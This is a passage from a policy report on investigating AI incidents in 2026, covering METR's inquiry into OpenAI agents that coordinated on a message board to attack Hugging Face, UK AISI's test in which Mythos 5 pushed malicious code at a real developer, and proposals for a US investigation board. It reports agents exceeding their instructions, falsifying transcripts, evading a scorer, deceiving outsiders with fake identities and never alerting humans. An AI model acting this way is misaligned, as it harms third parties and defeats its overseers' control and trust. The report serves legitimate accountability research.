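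OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and handed over nearly 1,200 transcripts. This time it had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, similar to a search the investigators had proposed. The new set partly overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. METR repeated its test and concluded that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

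The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators needed the third visit to discover that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts and to piece together how the large joint projects had developed. If they had written their report after two days, they would have based it on less than a third of the evidence and trusted the transcripts too much.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first batch of records to mislead anyone. It had searched for signs of an intrusion, which is a sensible first step but can miss relevant records. The episode shows why an investigator should not rely on a company's selection of its own records. The random check is a good method for any future investigator, with or without a subpoena, because it requires only two sets of records that should match.

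### What the investigators established

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. The outside report added how many agents had used it, how they had organised themselves and, most importantly, what goals they were pursuing.

According to the transcripts, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of starting the message board. But their reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for using a forbidden method. In a passage quoted by Platformer, Cotra wrote that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer, "not to get answer keys". Media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, which many readers took to mean stealing the answers.

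Hundreds of agents had attacked another company to get around a transcript check that OpenAI had never switched on in the scorer.

The right remedy depends on the agents' motive. A developer who believed the agents wanted the answers might store the answers more securely, which would have done little to stop these agents. The investigators' explanation points instead to the impossible tasks and to what the agents had inferred about their scoring.

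METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

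One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, around a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. It often assigned another agent to recruit volunteers for risky experiments. The recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to take part, although the experiment might ruin the volunteer's own task. In several cases the volunteer crashed or ended its own run while supplying useful information to the others.

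The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions. One agent carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical objections rarely made much difference, though one agent vetoed another's plan to email a real person to get access. The investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

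The investigators also reported that the agents were told in their prompt to use one specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other method. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt.

Outsiders probably could not have established most of this on their own. Hugging Face had the traces of the attack on its servers, but only OpenAI had the chains of thought. Ezell and colleagues had argued in 2025 that an investigator of AI agents would need this kind of record, and the inquiry supports their argument.

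### An AI witness reading the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so three people could not have read them in six days, or even in a year. The team used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. OpenAI raised the team's limit on using the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

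The AI analysts were fast but unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have been too harsh.

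METR said it could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysts. It noticed no specific lies but was not confident that it would have caught any. Deception was a concern because the same model had just cooperated with other agents on activity that it had recognised in its reasoning as unwanted.

The analysts also wrote more than a thousand pages, far more than the team could check. The investigators ran 12 automated searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. They did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

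METR defended its use of AI by saying that a similar investigation in the available time would have been "completely infeasible" without it. This is surely right, but the time available was partly OpenAI's choice. An investigator with months to work could have checked far more by hand. It could also have used a second model that was not involved in the incident. OpenAI would probably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but a model whose weights are public could run on OpenAI's premises.

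### What lay out of scope

The investigators could not examine the earlier misuse of message boards during training, which went back to May. They also could not examine how agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, or whether agents had used the board to attack targets unconnected with Hugging Face.

The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had spread, and whether the company's investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

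An accident board would probably have started with the subjects that METR had to leave out. OpenAI's own account contains several points at which the company might have prevented the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, which the staff on call traced to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline and made some repairs. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack began within days.

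OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". These statements leave open why an observation in May did not reach those leaders by July, who decided to restart the tests, and what those people knew. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and it brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings.

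The NTSB could criticise the FAA after the Washington air collision because its inquiry covered the FAA's decisions as well as the pilots' actions. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had permission to study the AI's actions, which correspond to those of the pilots.

### Who controlled the inquiry

Arnold and Llerena, the critics of the state reporting laws, objected in remarks quoted by Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They noted that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Several bills took up this idea that autumn.

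Senator Richard Blumenthal was harsher in a letter to OpenAI on 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He accused the company of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Other critics would not call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and would decide whether to invite the same people again.

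METR argued in its report that it was very valuable to bring in independent researchers early, while the company was still working out what had happened. OpenAI's staff had answered questions during an unusually busy period, and the company had shared more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted. METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside investigation of such incidents.

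METR also admitted in a footnote that its dependence on good relationships with AI companies "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. So did the investigators' awareness that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. METR stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

The admission is to METR's credit, but it is also the critics' best evidence. Readers cannot tell which sentences would have been more critical if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. An NTSB investigator can be as blunt as the facts warrant because Boeing cannot exclude the NTSB from future crash investigations.

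Even so, the report is not a whitewash. It told the public that 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company, that none had alerted a human, and that the investigators had been allowed to examine little of the incident. Without the report, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's own account in August 2026, which was much vaguer about the agents' reasoning.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

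On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR did not regard the Hugging Face breach as an isolated event, because its May report had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

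The proposed investigation has two parts. The first covers what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. In the second, investigators would look for the origin of the behaviour, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

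METR wanted investigators to have four kinds of access:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- automated searches of the training data, for example to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training

The most thorough investigations would also use ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see how its behaviour changes. This would be the closest AI equivalent to testing a suspect component after a crash, but even partly retraining a large model could cost far more.

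In the OpenAI inquiry, METR got most of the second item and some of the third. It spoke in depth with nine researchers and could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not use the main model or examine the training data. Its report therefore explains what the agents were trying to do much better than it explains why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it.

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower early inquiries could supply basic facts sooner. The August report is a narrow inquiry of this kind. No full root-cause investigation by outsiders has since been made public. The full investigation METR describes would concentrate on the model and its training, whereas an accident board would give at least as much attention to the managers who resumed the tests.

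### Standing access at Anthropic

In the autumn, the two companies went from inviting outsiders in after an incident to letting them work inside for longer periods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why. Third-party assessors, the outside organisations that a developer admits on agreed terms, had often tested only the finished model shortly before release. That testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's procedures and monitoring, which nobody can assess from the model alone.

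In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR had too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thought that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. The comparison with banks leaves out the main point, which is that a bank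 cannot dismiss its supervisor.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the arrangement with METR had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

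Anthropic's publication terms for METR are better than those METR had at OpenAI in August. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying it cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, but may not reveal what they covered.

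A developer might still withhold a great deal, as a report on a different subject soon showed. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the work, unpaid, for more than eleven weeks. METR said that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

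A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter dated 4 December that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

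The work had begun in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, and it did not concern an incident. METR used its freedom to tell readers how much was missing, which is more useful than cutting material without saying so. A parliamentary committee still could not see the evidence. If a future incident were caused by how Anthropic trains its models, the same commercial argument would apply to much of what an investigator most needs to publish.

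### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of these arrangements. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and will also ask whether such an attempt would be visible in a model's written reasoning. Apollo treated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential.

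Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He still welcomed it because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

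These pilots are closer to audits than to accident investigations. Apollo's and Transluce's staff will be studying chosen research questions when the next incident happens, and neither organization has announced that it has the right to set those questions aside and investigate the incident. Their presence could still help, because people who already know the company's systems would need less time to understand what went wrong.

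### The voluntary model and the six questions

1. Which events does it cover? The developer decides, and no level of harm obliges it to call anyone in. OpenAI admitted investigators to examine the Hugging Face attack but kept the related compromise of its own systems outside their scope. Anthropic's terms are broader, as METR may publish its own assessments of incidents there.

2. Who can start an inquiry? In August it was OpenAI, which also decided twice to extend the work. METR's staff at Anthropic have a better chance of hearing about a near miss from the people who saw it. They could then start asking questions without a formal invitation, for as long as Anthropic lets them stay.

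3. What evidence can it compel? None, and it cannot order a company to preserve anything. The voluntary model can still produce a great deal, as 1,300 transcripts show. But when OpenAI sealed the main model, METR had to accept it. The NTSB decides who tests a part from a crashed aircraft, and a similar power would have let investigators run that model under guard.

4. Who appoints it, and who pays? The company picks the investigators. METR's refusal of fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although it could not have analysed the evidence without OpenAI's credits. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. No public body chooses the assessors or can replace them.

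5. What does it publish? The August report contained detailed findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions, but no assessment of the planned remedies. Nothing obliged OpenAI to reply to it, as the US Secretary of Transportation must reply to an NTSB recommendation.

6. Can anyone use its findings in court? The law that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits does not cover a report by METR. California sued OpenAI over the breach less than three months after the investigators published, and its lawyers are free to read their work for leads, whatever a judge might later admit as evidence. The next developer to have such an incident will know this when it decides whether to invite anyone in.

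## AI safety institutes as investigators, 2023 to 2026

METR entered OpenAI at the company's invitation. Governments have their own experts at AI safety institutes who can read an agent's transcripts. In July 2026, the British institute had to investigate an incident that began in one of its own tests.

### Access by agreement

The British government launched its institute around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The US Commerce Department announced one the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both were meant to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to develop better tests, but their job did not include investigating accidents.

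Neither the British nor the American institute was created by its own law. The British one is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The Commerce Department set up the American one to help carry out an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The following month, British ministers renamed their institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither change needed a vote in the legislature. If an incident investigator had the same status, a minister could stop it from investigating discrimination cases without such a vote.

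The institutes get access to unreleased models mostly because companies agree to provide it. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Late that year they tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release. The institutes don't need permission to test models whose weights are public, and AISI has tested several.

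Voluntary access can be extensive. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations it did not offer the public, and internal security information. Anthropic changed some of its defences because of what the researchers found. Voluntary access gives a company free expert testing, and the company might be less open with an institute that could also compel it to answer.

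But a company can refuse to let an institute test its models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AISI test it first, although it had given similar US organisations access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

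Four weeks earlier, AISI had published an embarrassing report about the previous model, Mythos 5. No public evidence connects the two events, and Anthropic was then offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations. AISI eventually got access to Mythos 5.1 and tested it for a study published on 23 October. By then, however, Anthropic had released the model, so it was too late for AISI's findings to change the safeguards before launch.

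The US government has other ways to pressure a company. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and ITPro reported that Anthropic offered the government more early access in order to end the dispute. Access offered after such a dispute is voluntary only in a narrow sense. Britain has less leverage, since none of the largest American developers is headquartered there.

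### The international network

Governments announced a network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and launched it in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it took a name that better describes its work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

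Most of that work concerns how to test models. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint international exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The network met in Seoul again in July 2026 to continue working out best practice for evaluations.

The network's documents give it a small role in dealing with incidents. When governments announced it in 2024, Britain said the institutes would share information about models and monitor AI harms and safety incidents. The mission statement that members adopted that November covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Neither document gives the network a mandate to investigate or a right to evidence from companies.

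### An attack from inside a government test

In late July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

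On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. Staff then reviewed the transcripts and found that in ten runs, agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then looked for software the target network might use and chose a public project whose developer was not involved in the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and used fake identities to press the developer to accept it. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the agent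 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious code back. The developer never accepted the change.

Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. OpenAI's agents had done something similar on a much larger scale a few weeks earlier.

AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. It notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and helped remove what the agents had left there. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. AISI also searched its old tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

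AISI blamed its own test design as well as the models. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a configuration error also put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions ten times and tried to attack the forbidden route seven times, according to XenoSpectrum. METR found that impossible tasks had encouraged cheating at OpenAI, and they may have done so here too. But some of AISI's agents also went out of scope when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

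### Two investigations of Mythos 5

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the model's behaviour on 23 October. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI knew exactly how it had set up the test, and Anthropic knew how it had trained the model.

In the original run, Mythos 5 had called the developer a "persona", and AISI's central question was whether it had really believed it was attacking a fictional character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this by replaying the run from just before the attack.

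The researchers used compaction, a feature of long tasks in which a summary replaces an agent's history when it gets too long for the agent to handle. They removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access made up responses to the model's actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

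After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it returned to the task, it continued the attack in each of 25 replays, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

This is strong evidence against the most innocent explanation, that the model lacked information. It doesn't show what the model "believed", because a model's answer to a direct question may come from a different process than its behaviour in a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended, may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not check this because they lacked details of the training.

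Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have one. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, and the researchers called this a likely case of "motivated reasoning".

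They then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models did the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Rates for the other six models ranged from zero to 8%. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because its written reasoning described its tools' results as invented in 89% of runs.

Anthropic examined the same main transcript and those of eight other runs. Its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight other runs, the model repeatedly guessed the password of the computer running the test. Anthropic rated the main attack about as serious as an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library,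 but thought the new case departed slightly less from the task because the model had tried permitted methods first.

Anthropic was critical of its own model. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, described the behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty". Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models showed far less of this behaviour.

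According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, while AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated challenges, and the newer Anthropic models did this much more often.

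The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In AISI's simulated challenges, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, published before the two October studies, the rate of severely harmful actions fell only from about 80% to 30%. The tests measured different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither is very reassuring by itself.

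Anthropic is best placed to settle the dispute, since it could examine the training data or retrain a model without parts of it. But it also has the most to gain from a finding that its training improved. AISI has less at stake on this question but lacks the data. An investigator with the power to compel evidence could have demanded the training records and given them to researchers who worked for neither organisation.

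### When the tester investigates itself

AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also admitted that general security monitoring had detected the agents after the fact. It published all this within a week, whereas OpenAI took weeks to disclose the hijacked wiki.

Even so, AISI calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" in the report. This is odd in an accident investigation, and an outside investigator would have left that judgement to others.

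The larger gap is about the people who approved the test. On 21 July, four days before the agents' unsanctioned activity began, AISI published a study that found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the same day. AISI's agents still had open internet access that weekend, and nobody was watching the runs live. An accident board would ask who had seen these warnings, whether anyone proposed stopping the tests, and who decided to go ahead.

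Järviniemi and colleagues limited the October investigation to the model's alignment and did not mean it to answer these questions. AISI described its security changes elsewhere. The investigation is a very good study of the model, but a reader who saw only this account might conclude that the main lesson was about Anthropic's training.

Anthropic had the opposite incentive. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the company's first public statement called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Both statements are fair, and both draw attention to the tester. Two investigations helped because each organisation had reason to notice what the other might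 play down.

AISI also asked METR for an independent review. In August they were still working out its scope, and in October AISI said it was sharing the transcripts and "relevant access" but did not mention interviews with staff. For a review of its own separate incidents, Anthropic had agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period under review and talk to employees, who were free to share confidential information. A review of AISI needs at least the same terms to cover the decision to run the test.

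### Three roles for an institute

An institute could investigate incidents itself. The closest published support for this in Britain is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2024 proposal that the technology department, which includes AISI, should build the capacity to investigate AI incidents. AISI already acts as if this were part of its job, and wrote that the July behaviour was precisely the kind it "exists to uncover".

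AISI's expertise is the best argument for having it investigate incidents. Few organisations could have designed the replay experiments. Within weeks of the incident, AISI had used what it learned to test whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, would attack outsiders in similar simulated challenges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

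But AISI could not run the same test on Mythos 5.1, the direct successor of the model at fault, before its release. An investigator that depends on companies for access to their next models has a reason to treat them leniently. Giving AISI subpoena power would solve part of the problem, but it might make companies more guarded in voluntary testing, which now works fairly well. The industry raised the same objection to subpoena power for the Cyber Safety Review Board.

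An institute would also often be investigating a model that it had tested and found no fault with. Ministers control its budget and priorities as long as it is part of a government department. The British department has a second job of promoting the industry, so it might not welcome a harsh report on a company that was about to invest in the country.

These conflicts would shrink if the institute served as a technical laboratory for a separate board. The board would choose the cases, demand the evidence and write the conclusions, while the institute would replay runs and examine models on the board's instructions. The experts at the Athens Roundtable recommended a similar separation of technical expertise from legal authority, though they did not propose a board. Arnold and Llerena wanted a federal body that would work with outside experts such as METR, and an institute could fill the experts'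 role.

This arrangement resembles the NTSB's party system. It is the most convincing of the three roles because it uses what AISI has shown it can do and removes the decisions AISI is badly placed to make. But it needs a rule for cases like the one in July, when the laboratory itself is a party. In those cases the board would have to send the technical work to another institute.

The international network could be a useful pool of experts. An inquiry into a British test could borrow staff from Australia, Japan or Singapore, who would have had no part in approving it. The network's members have tested models together, but even the Athens recommendations, which gave the network a role in reporting standards, did not call for it to supply investigators.

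The experts would still need access to the evidence, which so far depends on each government's arrangements with each company. AISI and Anthropic let only a small number of people read the unredacted July transcripts. The US export restrictions of June 2026 cut off foreign users from Mythos 5, and a similar order could stop an international team from running the model it was investigating. White withheld METR's unredacted report from a committee of the British Parliament, but wrote in the same letter that Anthropic looked forward to continuing its work with AISI.

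## US proposals for a national investigation board, September to December 2026

Britain's institute could investigate the July attack because its staff had run the test and kept the transcripts, but no US agency had OpenAI's transcripts from the Hugging Face breach. Federal law did not require AI developers to report incidents or disclose which models they used internally, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

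Some members of Congress began by proposing emergency powers. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down a model that the government considered too dangerous. Companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such an order. These powers would help to stop an incident in progress, which is a different task from explaining one afterwards.

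A bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) published the same month would give the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The Secretary, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, would each choose at least one member. Officials also chose members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, and were able to dismiss them with a single memo.

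Others asked for an investigation of this one breach. Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged Congress to investigate immediately and called the breach a "historic inflection point" in AI's development. A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation with help from outside auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. The proposals for a permanent investigator came in September.

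### The call for a federal agency

On 8 September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called in The Guardian for a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. It would have the staff and resources to examine the AI systems involved and the power to compel documents and testimony. Their model was the NTSB, and they stressed that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for its investigators. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes much of their article.

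They also offered AI companies some safeguards. An investigation would open only "upon clear triggers" and would cover only the incident that prompted it. The law would protect certain confidential information. One agency would lead, with priority over others, so that companies would not have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

The demand for clear triggers is hard to reconcile with Arnold and Llerena's position in July that the duty to report should depend on how much could be learned from an incident. That is a reasonable test for requiring a short report, but a company facing a subpoena will want a firmer one. Congress could combine a broad duty to report with a narrower power to investigate, so that the board would at least learn of incidents it could not investigate.

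A week later the idea got some unexpected support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference on 15 September that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he named the FAA and the NTSB as models worth copying and said the industry needed a culture that learns quickly from accidents. Praising the NTSB does not commit OpenAI to accepting a board that can subpoena it, but it makes the principle of such a board harder for the company to oppose.

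The main advocacy groups had other priorities. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen set out its minimum requirements for any federal law in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026). The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further, but not for an investigation board. There is a case for putting these first, since a board's recommendations need a regulator to act on them and the United States has none for AI.

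### Senator Markey's bill

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September, according to his press release carried by Targeted News Service. He argued that the public was learning about the attacks "piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures.

*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board that closely resembles the NTSB. The President would appoint five members, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. Markey's design would therefore fix two of the Cyber Safety Review Board's main weaknesses.

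The board's main task would be to review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It would also study three other subjects:

- near misses, which Johnson describes as unauthorised hacks by agents that were "narrowly averted"
- systemic weaknesses in the AI supply chain
- gaps in federal oversight

The last of these would let the board criticise the government, as the NTSB does.

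Under the bill, the board would work separately from regulation and enforcement and "without assigning legal fault or liability", as a safety investigator does.

But the bill covers only part of what can go wrong with AI. In the earlier invented example, a cargo agent deleted a port's customs records using permissions it already had. A port may well count as critical infrastructure, but the board might be unable to investigate because the agent did not hack anything. A chatbot that encouraged users to harm themselves would be even less likely to fall within the board's remit.

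The named specialists are also better suited to investigating a conventional cyberattack than a misbehaving agent. Malware analysts could work out how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but METR's most useful finding, about why they did it, came from people who study how models reason. Markey's board would also need people with that expertise, either on its staff or borrowed from an AI safety institute.

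The board would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce. This could be useful, because the Commerce Department houses CAISI, the US institute that tests advanced models. It could also create conflicts of interest, because the department promotes American business and the board might have to examine a model that CAISI had tested. If coordination allowed the Secretary to delay a case or edit a report, the board's Senate-confirmed members would be much less independent than they seem.

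Markey's bill had not become law by early December 2026.

### The bipartisan bill of November

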